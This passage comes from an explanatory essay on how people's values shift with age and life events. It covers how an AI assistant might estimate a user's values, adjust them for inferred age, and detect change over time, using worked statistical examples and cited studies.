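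People also differ widely around these averages. In the Dutch panel, the standard deviation of individual yearly trends in universalism was 0.042, twice the average trend of 0.021. If these trends follow a bell curve, about three people in ten came to value universalism less while the average rose. Age, gender, birth cohort and time in the panel together explained less than 6% of the variation in any value, so an assistant could infer little about Mara from the average trajectory.

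### Why opposed values move apart

Changes in an individual's values have some structure. In *The Structure of Intra-Individual Value Change*, Bardi, Lee and colleagues (2009) studied 811 school students over nine months, 129 British university students over a year, another 119 over three months, and 135 Australian adults over two years. They subtracted each person's earlier score on a value from the later one, then mapped the values, placing those that tended to rise and fall together close to one another.

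The maps looked much like Schwartz's circle. Among the school students, the only difference was that two pairs of neighbouring values swapped places. When a value became more important to someone, its neighbours tended to rise slightly and the values opposite it tended to fall. The pattern was less clear after three months, when stimulation appeared near tradition and conformity. Vecchione and colleagues also found that changes in the nineteen values followed the circle.

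Bardi and colleagues attribute this to the discomfort of holding conflicting priorities. Suppose Mara comes to care more about both conformity and self-direction, and her manager asks her to do something she objects to. Obeying would conflict with her wish to act independently, and refusing would conflict with her wish to fit in. After enough episodes like this, one of the two values is likely to become less important to her.

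Centring could produce some of this pattern by itself, since centred scores can't all rise. If ten equally variable changes have to add up to zero, the average correlation between them is −1/9, even when nothing connects the values. Bardi and colleagues reply that centring forces some values to fall when others rise, but doesn't determine which ones. Their reply is a good defence of the circular pattern, but it doesn't show that opposed values move in opposite directions in absolute terms. The Australian adults chose the most and least important values from short lists, which avoids centring but still lets one value rise only if others fall. Parenthood could therefore still make Mara care more about both security and adventure than she did before.

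If conflicting priorities cause discomfort, people who have them should change their values more. Daniel, Bardi and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Value Incoherence Precedes Value Change*, using 13 samples totalling 7,126 children and adolescents from six countries. They measured incoherence by how poorly a child's ratings fitted a map of the values. A child who rated achievement very high and power, its neighbour on the map, very low would fit badly, as would one who rated two opposed values equally high.

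Children with less coherent values changed more afterwards. The average correlation between low coherence and later change was between .29 and .40 with a map based on the child's own sample, and between .15 and .20 with Schwartz's theoretical circle. Of the 88 correlations, 80 were positive and statistically significant, although they came from overlapping analyses of the same 13 samples. The correlation varied a lot between samples, and age explained almost none of that variation.

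Careless answers could produce a similar result. A child who ticks boxes at random will have an incoherent profile and give different answers next time, even if their values haven't changed. The researchers had not preregistered their analysis, and they tried several measures of change, though the results were consistent across them. They studied young people because adults' values change slowly, so it isn't clear that the finding would apply to Mara. If she rates both her career and tradition very highly, an assistant might reasonably check her profile more often, but it shouldn't assume that one of them is about to matter less to her.

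### Life events

Major life events are a more obvious reason for values to change. Bardi and colleagues gave the Australian adults a list of events, each scored by how disruptive it usually is, from 20 points for changing schools to 100 for the death of a spouse. People with more points had changed their values more over the two years, with a correlation of .25. Older people had changed theirs slightly less (−.15). Together, events and age explained about 8% of the differences in how much people's values changed.

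The points didn't predict which way a person would change. Tradition was the only value that changed more in people with more points, and it didn't consistently rise or fall. Bardi and colleagues suggest that a shock may make some people more devout and lead others to abandon their faith.

*Do Values Change After Major Life Events?* (Pop and David, 2026) combined 35 studies that measured values before and after events such as education, emigration, war and economic crises. The average effect was 0.328 standard deviations, which Pop and David call small. If ratings follow a bell curve, a rise of that size would put about 63% of people above the old average, up from 50%.

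That average is a poor guide to any particular event. About 98% of the variation between results reflected real differences between them rather than chance, and Pop and David themselves consider this too much for a single global effect. Some of the separate estimates were much larger:

| Event | Conservation | Self-transcendence | Self-enhancement | Openness to change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| War or terrorism | 0.94 | – | – | – |
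| Economic events | 0.79 | 0.20 | 0.37 | 0.23 |
| Programmes designed to change values | – | 0.51 | 0.50 | – |
| Education | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.23 |
| Emigration | 0.22 | – | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| Passing of time | 0.46 | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.36 |

A dash means Pop and David list no significant result. The two largest figures come from only three and two samples. The passing of time (bottom row) had about as much effect as education and more than emigration, so some of the change that follows an event would probably have happened anyway.

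All the figures are positive, even for opposed groups of values. If they represent increases, people came to care more about everything, which doesn't fit the pattern Bardi and colleagues found. But Pop and David didn't predict a direction of change, so the figures may measure only its size. In that case, even random differences between two surveys would make the average positive.

The birth of a child, the event most relevant to Mara, showed no significant effect. But Smallenbroek and colleagues cite work by Lönnqvist and colleagues in which new mothers' priorities shifted towards conservation. An assistant could therefore use the birth as an occasion to ask Mara what matters to her, but it shouldn't rewrite her profile just because she has become a parent.

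### Age, period and cohort

In the New Zealand study, older people cared more about conservation than younger people did, yet participants came to care less about it over three years. Both findings can be correct, because age is only one of three influences the study could have picked up. Another is a period effect, which changes everyone's values at a particular time, as a recession might. The third is a cohort effect, a lasting difference between people born at different times.

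Suppose each influence follows a straight line. Leaving out a constant, the average importance of a value is then

$$v = a \cdot \text{age} + p \cdot \text{year} + c \cdot \text{birth year}$$

where $a$, $p$ and $c$ are the slopes for age, period and cohort. Now add some number $k$ to the age slope, subtract it from the period slope and add it to the cohort slope:

$$(a+k) \cdot \text{age} + (p-k) \cdot \text{year} + (c+k) \cdot \text{birth year} = v + k\,(\text{age} - \text{year} + \text{birth year})$$

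Age equals year minus birth year, so the last bracket is always zero and the prediction is still $v$. Every value of $k$ therefore fits the data equally well. The three slopes are not identifiable, in the sense used for Mara's choices, and following more people for longer wouldn't change that.

To see how much this matters, imagine that ratings of conservation fall by 0.02 points a year among the people in a study. In any one survey, however, people who are a year older rate it 0.01 points higher. Here are three explanations that fit both facts:

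| Explanation | Age slope | Period slope | Cohort slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| No period effect | −0.02 | 0 | −0.03 |
| No cohort effect | +0.01 | −0.03 | 0 |
| No age effect | 0 | −0.02 | −0.01 |

In the top row, people become less conservative as they age, and those born later start out less conservative than those born earlier. In the middle row, ageing makes people more conservative, but the period they live through makes everyone less so. Between the ages of 24 and 60, ageing alone would lower Mara's rating by 0.72 points in the top row and raise it by 0.36 in the middle one.

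The data do determine some combinations of the slopes. Following the same people reveals $a + p$, which is −0.02 in every row, and comparing ages within one survey reveals $a - c$, which is always 0.01. With enough different cohorts, researchers can also tell whether the effect of age speeds up or slows down, because $k$ changes only the straight-line part. To go further, they have to assume something that the data can't confirm:

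| Assumption | Who makes it | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Generations don't differ | Researchers who survey people of all ages once and read the differences as ageing | A lasting difference between generations looks like a change that everyone will go through |
| Values stop changing after youth | Political scientists such as Ronald Inglehart, who read age differences as generational | Any later change has to be a period effect, so the question of adult change is settled in advance |
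| Historical events had no effect | Researchers who follow one generation and read its changes as ageing | The effects of a crisis look like the effects of age |
| Economic figures capture the period effect | Smallenbroek and Stanciu, who adjust for unemployment and growth | Wars, terrorist attacks and slow cultural trends can still distort the estimates for age and cohort |
| Everyone in a band of birth years has the same cohort effect | Smallenbroek and Stanciu, who use bands of a few years | The division between age and cohort can depend on where the bands begin and end |

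The German studies followed a single generation. Nearly all the participants were born between 1965 and 1978, so they reached their thirties at about the same time. Smallenbroek and colleagues suggest that the activists' openness to change fell because careers and young children left them little time for it. They also point to the economic crisis of 2007–2008. Since the participants aged together, the study can't separate these explanations.

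Two analyses of the Dutch panel show how much the choice of assumptions can matter. Leijen and colleagues used four broad generations and only the 1,599 people who took part in every survey. Smallenbroek and Stanciu later used narrower bands of birth years and far more people. The two teams found similar differences between older and younger people on most values, but Leijen and colleagues attributed them to generation, and Smallenbroek and Stanciu mostly to age. Hedonism was the only value for which both teams found a generational difference.

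For some purposes, an assistant doesn't need to know who is right. If it has just met a 34-year-old, it can base a first guess at her values on the current differences between age groups, whatever their cause. But to predict what Mara will value at 60, it needs to know whether today's 60-year-olds developed their priorities as they aged or have had them since they were young.

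## Adjusting an estimate for a person's inferred age or life stage

Suppose Mara's brother, who is 16, starts using the same assistant. It knows almost nothing about him except his age, and his age could lead it to adjust four things:

| What the assistant adjusts | How his age might matter |
|---|---|
| Starting estimate | What it assumes about his values before he has said much |
| Interpretation | What it infers from a remark such as "I can't wait to leave home" |
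| Expected rate of change | How soon it stops relying on what he said last year |
| Permissions | What it will do for him, whatever his values are |

Each adjustment needs its own justification. A rule against helping 16-year-olds buy alcohol can be sensible, but it isn't evidence of how much a particular 16-year-old boy values excitement. If teenagers' values change quickly, the assistant has a reason to ask him again next year, but that doesn't mean he is wrong about what he values now.

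### Averaging a person with a group

Suppose one long conversation with him suggests a score of 5.0 for security. This evidence, $x$, contains errors with a variance of $\sigma^2$. The assistant also knows that people in some group he belongs to have an average score of $\mu$, and that their true scores vary around it with a variance of $\tau^2$. If both kinds of variation follow bell curves, his most probable true score is the $v$ that minimises

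$$\frac{(x - v)^2}{\sigma^2} + \frac{(v - \mu)^2}{\tau^2}$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives a weighted average of the personal evidence and the group mean:

$$\hat v = w\,x + (1 - w)\,\mu \qquad\qquad w = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2}$$

If the two variances are equal, so are the weights. When the assistant uses the mean for all users, 4.0, his estimate is 4.5. If it instead groups him with other teenagers, whose mean is 3.4, his estimate falls to 4.2, even though he has said nothing new.

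The choice of group matters less as he says more. If he has five equally informative conversations with independent errors, and they also average 5.0, the weight on his own evidence rises from 1/2 to 5/6. The two estimates then become 4.83 and 4.73.

However, chats contain much less evidence about tradition than about self-direction, so the group mean will keep determining his tradition score long after it has stopped affecting his self-direction score. He is also unlikely to correct an assumption about something he never discusses.

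### How much age reveals about values

The formula gives the group mean a lot of weight only if people in the group are alike, and people of the same age are not very alike. Gvirtz, Montecchi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Values Across the Lifespan*, analysed answers from 80,814 people aged 18 to 75 who took an online quiz run by TIME magazine. The quiz matched people with Star Wars characters on the basis of twenty portrait items, two for each of Schwartz's ten values. The researchers tried to predict people's ages from their answers, and then to pick the older of two people drawn at random:

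| Values used for the prediction | Variation in age explained | Older person identified (50% by guessing) |
|---|---|---|
| Four broad groups | 4.2% | About 56% |
| Ten values | 9.6% | About 60% |
| Twenty single items | 12.2% | About 61% |

More complex machine-learning methods did about as well as ordinary linear regression. Accuracy was higher when the two people were far apart in age, and averaged about 81% for single items when the gap was at least 36 years.

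An assistant that knows someone's age needs the reverse prediction, from age to values. The share of variation that two quantities explain in each other through a straight-line relationship is the same in both directions. All four broad groups together explain at least as much of the variation in age as any one of them does alone, so age can explain at most 4.2% of the variation in any one broad group. If people's scores have a standard deviation of 1, the typical error of a prediction that uses age is therefore at least

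$$\sqrt{1 - 0.042} \approx 0.98$$

Knowing someone's age reduces the error in an estimate of their values by about 2% at most. For a single questionnaire item, age explains at most 12.2% of the variance, which would reduce the error by about 6%.

The same ceiling limits how far age should move an estimate. The expected scores of two people ten years apart in age should differ by no more than about 0.2 standard deviations on a broad group. If the standard deviation is one point, the 0.6-point gap between the two groups in the example above would correspond to an age difference of about thirty years or more, so an assistant that moved Mara's scores that far between ages 24 and 34 would be overreacting.

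These figures could be too low for the general population. The quiz takers were mostly young, with an average age of 27.5 and a standard deviation of 10.3 years, and a sample with few older people makes age look less informative. If the same straight-line relationship held in a population where ages had a standard deviation of 17 years, the 4.2% ceiling would rise to about 11%, and the error would narrow by 5% to 6%. The ceiling also misses curved relationships, such as a value that rises until age 40 and then falls. In *Patterns of value change during the life span*, Gouveia, Vione and colleagues found both straight and curved patterns among 36,845 Brazilians aged 12 to 65.

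The quiz has other limits. It excluded anyone under 18, so it provides no direct evidence about Mara's brother. Participants chose to take it, and 43% of them were in the United States. It compared people of different ages instead of following the same people over time, so the differences could reflect generation as much as ageing. Participants also didn't report whether they had children or had retired, which might be more informative than their age.

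The right adjustment also depends on where the reference group comes from. In the quiz data, hedonism declined with age, but Smallenbroek and Stanciu found that older people in the Netherlands gave it a higher priority than younger people did. The two studies scored answers differently, which may explain part of the conflict. A developer who used the quiz averages for Dutch users could still adjust their scores in the wrong direction.

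Average ratings of self-transcendence rose slightly with age in the quiz data, but self-transcendence has a negative coefficient in the same study's regression, which predicts age from all four broad groups. The coefficient reflects differences among people with the same scores on the other three groups, so it doesn't measure the overall age trend. A system that used it as the age trend would lower Mara's benevolence score as she got older, when it should raise it slightly.

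Broad groups of values can also hide differences between the values in them. When Gvirtz and colleagues used all twenty items together, a high rating for being successful predicted a younger age, while a high rating for being a leader predicted an older one. Both items belong to self-enhancement, so combining them loses some of the information about age.

### How systems estimate age

Many users never state their age, or state a false one, so some companies estimate it. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) describes a model that estimates whether a ChatGPT account's owner is under 18. The model uses the account's age, the times of day the person is active, patterns of use over time and the person's stated age. OpenAI's current help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, also lists the general topics a person talks about. The prediction can change over time and can override the date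 of birth given at sign-up. When the prediction is uncertain, ChatGPT treats the person as under 18, and adults can then prove their age with a selfie or an identity document. Biometric Update's *For ChatGPT, OpenAI rolls out age inference system similar to YouTube’s* compares the system to YouTube's.

Neither of OpenAI's pages gives an error rate. The Wall Street Journal reported that the system classed minors as adults about 12% of the time, according to Keegan's *Amid safety failures, ChatGPT’s planned “adult mode” caused concern within OpenAI*. The Decoder reports that about 100 million under-18s use ChatGPT each week, so a 12% error rate would affect about 12 million of them.

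An independent test was less favourable. *ChatGPT for Teens*, an assessment by the American non-profit Common Sense Media, reports that none of the testers' accounts registered as adult switched to the teenage version over many days, even after testers said they were 13 and the chatbot acknowledged it. A handful of accounts is too few to estimate an error rate for all users, but a direct statement of age is about the clearest evidence a system could get.

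The system also makes the opposite error of treating adults as teenagers. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes such cases but gives no rate. Even a low rate could affect many people, because most users are adults. Suppose the system correctly flags 88 million of 100 million minors and wrongly flags 5% of 900 million adults, where the 5% is an invented rate. The 45 million wrongly flagged adults would be about a third of everyone it treats as a teenager. An adult who is shown a more restricted chatbot is inconvenienced, but can fix the error with a selfie. If a developer also used the label to adjust value profiles, about a third of those adjustments would be based on the wrong age group, and the users might never find out.

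A language model can also estimate a user's age even if nobody designed it to. An informal online write-up, *Do LLMs Change Their Minds About Their Users… and Know It?*, looked for such estimates in Llama-3.2-3B, a small model from Meta. Its author used 600 invented conversations in which the user was a child, an adolescent, an adult or an older adult, and trained probes (simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations) to tell the four groups apart. Some probes reached 95% accuracy.

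That figure probably overstates how well the method would work on real people. GPT-3.5 wrote the conversations to fit each age group, and the author found that age-typical nouns drove the result. A message about dinosaurs and candy activated the probe for children, and one about retirement activated the probe for older adults. The method could easily misjudge the age of a palaeontologist or a 24-year-old worried about her pension.

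Asking a model how old it thinks someone is may not reveal its internal estimate. In one study, Llama answered "child" for most conversations when asked directly, whichever age group the user came from. Yet shifting its activations towards an age group changed some of its recommendations. For example, it recommended *The Hobbit* when shifted towards a child and *The Alchemist* when shifted towards an older adult. The author judged these changes by eye, and larger models may behave differently. Even so, an assistant with no recorded age for Mara could be adjusting its advice to an age it has inferred.

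### Counting the same remark twice

An assistant that infers a person's age and values from the same conversation can count the same evidence twice. Suppose a new user writes that she would rather have adventures than a pension. The assistant takes this as a sign that she is young, so it lowers its starting estimate of how much she values security. It then lowers the estimate again because the remark is also direct evidence that she doesn't prize security.

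To see the size of the error, imagine that half of all users are young, and that 30% of young users and 70% of older ones prize security. These groups differ far more than real ones do. Suppose also that 20% of people who prize security would make the remark, compared with 60% of those who don't, whatever their age. Half of all users prize security, so the probability that this user does is

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.2}{0.5 \times 0.2 + 0.5 \times 0.6} = 25\%$$

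The remark also raises the probability that she is young from 50% to 60%. If the assistant concludes that she is young and starts again from 30%, it gets

$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.2}{0.3 \times 0.2 + 0.7 \times 0.6} \approx 13\%$$

Most of this error comes from treating a 60% guess as a fact. An assistant that instead started from a mixture of 60% young and 40% older users would estimate 22%. That is closer to the right answer but too low, because the assistant would still be using the remark twice.

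If she had given her date of birth and it showed that she was young, 13% would have been correct. The arithmetic is identical, but the date of birth is new information, whereas an age guessed from the remark is not. The correct method considers age and values together:

$$P(\text{value}, \text{age} \mid \text{remark}) \propto P(\text{age})\; P(\text{value} \mid \text{age})\; P(\text{remark} \mid \text{value}, \text{age})$$

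The remark appears only once. If its probability depends on the value and not on age, as in this example, summing over the possible ages gives 25% again, so guessing her age was unnecessary.

Double counting can also spread an error from one value to others. If Mara writes about pensions because she values security, an assistant might wrongly infer that she is about 60 and raise its estimates of how much she values tradition and conformity. Compatible values tend to go together, so her concern for security may justify a small increase in those estimates. The assistant would then add a second increase based on the wrong age.

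OpenAI uses its age prediction to decide which protections apply, so considering topics doesn't cause this double counting. Topics would be counted twice if a developer passed the predicted age to a system that estimated values from the same chats. A verified age avoids the problem. How long an account has existed and what time of day it is used are safer signals than topics, although someone who is often online at three in the morning may differ in values as well as in age.

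### What a remark means at different ages

Age can be more useful for interpreting a remark than for setting a starting estimate. Suppose 80% of 16-year-olds who prize independence say they can't wait to leave home, and so do 60% of those who don't. If the assistant starts with a 50% estimate that Mara's 16-year-old brother prizes independence, hearing him say this should raise the estimate to only 57%. Among 34-year-olds who live with their parents, the figures might be 60% and 15%, and the same remark would raise the estimate from 50% to 80%.

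The assistant treats the brother's words as weaker evidence because so many people in his situation say the same thing, not because he is young. The percentages in this example are invented. A developer would have to get real ones from people of various ages whose values were known from another source, such as a questionnaire. Without them, a language model may rely on stereotypes about how teenagers talk.

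Age also affects how long evidence remains useful, because people's values become more stable relative to one another's as they get older. Suppose the assistant has a teenager's scores for security from last year (5.0) and this month (4.0), each equally accurate at the time. If it expects no change, it should average them to 4.5. If a year of change adds as much variance as the original error did, the older score's weight drops from 1/2 to 1/3, and the estimate becomes 4.33. Both scores are his own, so this adjustment doesn't pull his estimate towards other teenagers' scores.

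No one seems to have directly tested whether adjusting for life stage makes inferred values more accurate. Neither Koo and colleagues nor Yun and colleagues compared estimates from chats with and without such an adjustment, and their participants were mostly too close in age for a good test. The nearest evidence comes from Abdel Haq and colleagues, who found that telling GPT-5.4 people's ages and family circumstances hardly improved its predictions of their choices. A proper test would need chats and questionnaire scores from participants ranging from their teens to their seventies. It should also measure accuracy separately for people who are unusual for their age, because an adjustment that improved accuracy on average could make their estimates worse.

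### Whether to discount young people's values

Companies justify age-based permissions as a way to protect users. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) describes a version for users aged 13 to 17 with stronger safeguards around topics such as self-harm and eating disorders. It is also meant to redirect teenagers to step-by-step help if they seem to be taking a shortcut with homework. OpenAI justifies its restrictions on sensitive content by citing differences in how teenagers perceive risk, control impulses, respond to peers and regulate emotions. The effectiveness of the safeguards is disputed. Dupré (2026), in *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds*, quotes Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media, who says that in its tests the new version didn't act very differently from the previous one.

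Rules like these apply equally to cautious and reckless 16-year-olds, so they don't require any estimate of what a particular teenager values. According to OpenAI's *What changes when a ChatGPT user turns 18*, the teenage protections end at 18, although turning 18 doesn't suddenly change a person's values.

It is harder to say whether an assistant should also discount what a teenager says he values. Suppose Mara's brother writes that music matters more to him than anything else and that he wants to leave school for it. One argument for treating this as a phase is that his priorities may well change, as the low correlations between students' scores at 15 and 18 suggest. Leaving school is also hard to reverse. On this view, adults, and the systems they build, should keep a young person's future open until he is mature enough to choose for himself.

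The low correlations are a good reason to doubt that music will still come first when he is 18, but they aren't evidence against it coming first now. The risk of leaving school is a reason to be careful about that decision. An assistant can record that he cares intensely about music and still explain how he could finish school while playing in a band. If it lowers the score for music, it will also give him worse advice about safe matters, such as how to spend a free Saturday.

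Postponing a teenager's choices can limit his future options. Someone who gives up an instrument at 16 may not be able to become a professional musician at 25. If an assistant dismisses a teenager's interest in music and suggests he spend more time on other subjects, it could close off the future he is most likely to want.

Critics of discounting also object that it stereotypes people. If the assistant believes the teenager's values are a phase, he will find it hard to prove otherwise, because insisting can look like teenage stubbornness and changing his mind seems to confirm the belief. Defenders can reply that ignoring his age isn't neutral either, since the assistant would then start from the average of all users, most of whom are adults. This is a fair defence of using age in a starting estimate, but it is much weaker once he has spent months talking about music, when the evidence about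 him in particular should have most of the weight.

Another objection is that discounting is disrespectful, because it treats a sincere statement as a symptom of his age instead of something he might have good reasons for. People also apply it selectively. In the German public sample, most change happened between the mid-twenties and the mid-thirties, so the same reasoning would let an assistant dismiss Mara's wish at 24 to live near her family, which few people would accept. Defenders might answer that adults are entitled to make their own mistakes, while teenagers have that right only in part. But that argument is about who should decide. It justifies limiting what the assistant will help him do, but it doesn't justify giving music a lower score.

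The case for discounting is weaker still for older people. Suppose a man of 70 tells an assistant that he wants to sell his house and travel, and the assistant lowers its estimate of how much he values adventure because older people tend to be more cautious. The argument from immaturity doesn't apply to him, and if he postpones the trip to keep his options open, he may never go.

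## Detecting that one person's values have changed

At 24, Mara spent four Saturdays in five with her family. At 27 she spends fewer, and her assistant has to decide whether she cares less about them. If it ignores the change, its advice may suit the person she was three years ago, but if it reacts to every busy month, its estimate of her values will keep shifting. The right balance depends on how quickly people's values change and how noisy the evidence is.

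### Following a value that moves

The basic tracking model assumes that a value $v$ drifts slightly between observations, and that each observation $x$ contains random error:

$$v_t = v_{t-1} + d_t \qquad\qquad x_t = v_t + e_t$$

The drift $d_t$ has a variance of $q$, and the error $e_t$ has a variance of $r$. After each observation, the assistant moves its estimate part of the way towards what it has just seen:

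$$\hat v_t = \hat v_{t-1} + K_t\,(x_t - \hat v_{t-1})$$

The fraction $K_t$ is the gain. If the previous estimate's error has a variance of $P_{t-1}$, the most accurate choice of gain is

$$K_t = \frac{P_{t-1} + q}{P_{t-1} + q + r}$$

and the new estimate's error then has a variance of $P_t = K_t\,r$. This is the same kind of weighted average that combines a person's evidence with a group mean, except that the assistant's own earlier estimate takes the place of the mean.

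Let $r$ be 1. If $q$ is 0 and the assistant starts with no information, its estimate is the plain average of everything it has seen, so the 50th observation has a weight of only 0.02. Suppose that security becomes one point more important to Mara after that observation. Ten observations later, only 10 of the 60 reflect the change, so the estimate has moved just 17% of the way to the new value. It would take 40 more to get halfway.

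If $q$ is 0.04 instead, the gain $K$ settles at about 0.18. After $n$ observations the estimate has recovered $1 - (1-K)^n$ of the shift, which is 86% when $n$ is ten.

The model's uncertainty also grows by $q$ at every step, even when no evidence arrives. If Mara returns after 25 steps away, the gain for her first new observation rises from 0.18 to 0.54, because the old estimate may be out of date.

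### Sudden changes and false alarms

A higher gain also makes the estimate more sensitive to noise. With a gain of 0.18, the estimate is only about as precise as an average of ten observations, even if the assistant has years of data. If Mara's values haven't changed, her estimated score will still be wrong by half a point or more about 11% of the time.

A change-point model assumes that a value stays constant until it jumps, as it might after a bereavement. Suppose a long record puts Mara's score for security at 4.0, and the assistant thinks there is a 1% chance that it has just risen to 5.0. With $r$ at 1, each new observation $x$ multiplies the odds of a rise by $e^{x - 4.5}$. Ten observations that average 5.0 multiply the odds by 148, which raises the probability from 1% to 60%. The table compares this model with the other two methods, using the average of the two possible scores, weighted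 by their probabilities, as its estimate:

| Method | Recovered after 5 observations | After 10 | After 15 | Chance of being wrong by half a point or more after 10 observations with no shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average, with 50 earlier observations | 9% | 17% | 23% | 0.01% |
| Constant gain of 0.18 | 63% | 86% | 95% | 11% |
| Change-point model | 11% | 60% | 95% | 0.1% |

The change-point model does better in this example than it would in practice, because it was given the size of the jump and its possible times in advance. A realistic version has to consider jumps of many sizes at many times, so it needs more evidence to identify one. Change-point models also handle gradual change poorly. They may miss it for a long time or split it into several jumps.

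Another option is to discount old data. A constant gain of 0.18 already does this, since each observation counts 82% as much as the one after it. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) also uses a constant update size so that its estimates can follow a reward function that jumps at unknown times. *Right Now, Wrong Then* (2024) adapts direct preference optimisation, a way of training language models on comparisons between answers, to preferences that drift. In an artificial test with known drift, the adapted method did better than the standard one, which treats old and new comparisons alike. A simpler version uses only the data in a recent sliding window. That would work well if Mara had changed, but it would throw away good evidence if she hadn't.

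False alarms also accumulate when an assistant checks often. Testing one value every week at the usual 5% significance level produces an average of 2.6 false alarms a year for a person who never changes. Testing all nineteen values weekly produces about 49.

### How much answers vary anyway

An assistant can estimate the drift variance per step, $q$, and the noise variance, $r$, from the observations, because the difference between two observations $n$ steps apart has a variance of $2r + nq$. With $r$ at 1 and $q$ at 0.04, this is 2.04 for neighbouring observations and 4 for observations 50 steps apart. Differences between observations close together depend mostly on the noise, so estimating the drift takes a long record.

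For broad values, $q = 0.04$ is probably much too high if the assistant hears from Mara every week. It would mean that her score typically moves by about 1.4 points in a year on a six-point scale, while the studies of adults found changes of a fraction of a standard deviation over many years. A high $q$ makes more sense for a preference such as how blunt she wants advice to be.

In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) measured how much people's choices vary over a short period. Participants repeatedly chose which of two invented patients should receive a kidney. The main analysis covers 404 people who completed at least three of five sessions, spread over up to two weeks. Each session had 60 pairs of patients, including six pairs that appeared twice in every session.

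On average, participants changed their answer to the same pair 6–20% of the time, and more often when the pair involved more trade-offs. At 24, Mara worked on 20 Saturdays in 100, which made her as variable as someone who departs from their usual answer 20% of the time. Working those Saturdays therefore needn't mean that her values were changing.

But some of the variation was not random. The researchers fitted a separate model to each participant's answers in each session, and the models agreed less when the sessions were further apart. Some participants seemed to simplify their decisions by relying on fewer facts about the patients, perhaps because they had thought the problem through or because they wanted to finish the survey faster. Keswani and colleagues argue that an AI system should follow changes that come from thinking the problem through and ignore those that come from wanting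 to finish faster, but that choices alone reveal little about how or why people change.

### Mara's next hundred Saturdays

Over her next 100 comparable Saturdays, Mara chose her family 65 times, down from 80. In the exponential choice model, the log-odds of choosing family fell from 1.386 to

$$\ln\frac{0.65}{0.35} = 0.619$$

The difference is 0.767, with a standard error of 0.326, so $z$ is about 2.35. A difference this large would happen by chance only about 2% of the time, so something has probably changed, unless the assistant picked this result from many tests.

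What changed is much less clear. If β is still 1, the difference in value between a family Saturday and a shift's pay has fallen from 1.386 to 0.619. But the data fit equally well if that difference is still 1.386 and β has dropped to 0.45. In that case, Mara cares about her family as much as ever but chooses less carefully, perhaps because she is exhausted.

To separate the two explanations, the assistant needs a comparison it can assume is stable. Suppose Mara used to choose a direct train over an equally cheap one with a change 90 times in 100, and she has no new reason to like changing trains. If β has dropped to 0.45, her log-odds for the direct train should shrink in the same proportion as they did for family, from 2.197 to 0.981, and she should now choose it only 73% of the time. If only her values have changed, she should still choose it 90% of the time.

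Suppose she takes the direct train on 88 of her next 100 journeys. This result is about 800 times as likely if she chooses as consistently as before than if β has dropped to 0.45. The assistant can also use it to correct its estimate:

$$\frac{\beta_{\text{new}}}{\beta_{\text{old}}} = \frac{\ln(0.88/0.12)}{\ln(0.90/0.10)} \approx 0.91 \qquad\qquad \frac{0.619}{0.91} \approx 0.68$$

In the old units, the difference between family and pay has fallen from 1.386 to about 0.68, so almost none of the change in her choices comes from a change in how consistent they are.

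This conclusion depends on two assumptions that we can't check from her choices. Mara has to value direct trains as much as before, which might not be true if she now travels with a baby. She also has to be equally consistent about trains and Saturdays, although she may buy tickets at lunchtime and answer her manager when she is tired. Several unrelated comparisons would make a stronger test, because a general drop in β should move her choice rates in all of them towards 50%.

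Response times might also help, since people tend to decide faster when one option is clearly better. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) shows theoretically that combining response times with choices can make a reward function's parameters identifiable when preferences change. Outside an experiment, though, Mara might reply slowly to a shift request only because she hadn't seen it.

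Even if β hasn't changed, Mara's values may not have changed either. The static ambiguities of choice data still apply, and there are other explanations to consider:

| What may have changed | Example | A useful check |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | She thinks her parents want Saturdays to themselves | See whether she goes back to her old pattern after learning otherwise |
| Options | A shift pays half as much again, or her brother has moved out | Compare only Saturdays with similar pay and the same people at home |
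| Audience | A new manager notices who volunteers | Compare shifts she requests privately with those she accepts in front of others |

A pay rise could explain the whole fall. Suppose a family Saturday was worth 2.92 to Mara and a shift's pay was worth 1.53, giving the original difference of 1.39. If pay rises by 50% and its value rises in proportion, the shift is worth 2.30 and the difference falls to 0.62, even though neither her values nor her consistency has changed. The audience matters even more for conversations. If Mara starts using an account that her colleagues can read, she may write more about ambition and less about her mother without caring any less about her.

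The assistant's own advice may also have changed what the person wants. That would be a real change in their values, but it wouldn't be independent evidence that the advice was right.

### Inferring reward functions that change

Inverse reinforcement learning usually assumes a fixed reward function. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025) explain in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* that relaxing this assumption makes an already ambiguous problem worse. Over a fixed number of time steps, behaviour leaves one unknown for each situation at each step, so ten steps leave ten times as many unknowns as one. An assistant could then explain any change in Mara's behaviour with many different accounts of what she wanted over time.

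Researchers therefore add assumptions about how rewards change. *An Offline Time-aware Apprenticeship Learning Framework for Evolving Reward Functions* (2023) describes earlier methods in which rewards can differ between sequences of actions but not within one. Some of these methods group sequences that seem to share a reward function. Other methods, according to Shehab and colleagues, assume that rewards follow a random walk, as in the tracking model, or that the researcher already knows how many reward functions there are.

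Shehab and colleagues instead look for the explanation with the fewest changes. Their algorithm starts at the last time step and works backwards for as long as a single reward function can explain the behaviour. When none can, it records a change and starts a new stretch. They prove this finds the smallest number of changes without searching every combination. Their second method assumes the rewards at every step combine the same few features, in proportions that can change. This resembles a value profile in which the list of values stays the same while their importance changes.

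The explanation with the fewest changes may not be the correct one. The method would represent a slow drift as a series of sudden changes. It assumes that the consistency of a person's choices stays fixed, so it could misclassify Mara's exhaustion as a new reward function. It also assumes that people plan with full knowledge of how their rewards will change, so Mara at 24 would already have been preparing for what she would want at 27. The researchers tested the method in small grid worlds, where such assumptions can hold exactly.

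### Everyday preferences before and after life events

Conversations contain a different kind of evidence, because people often mention the event that changed them. In *HorizonBench*, Li, Paranjape and colleagues (2026) studied how often events change preferences, then tested whether language models detect these changes.

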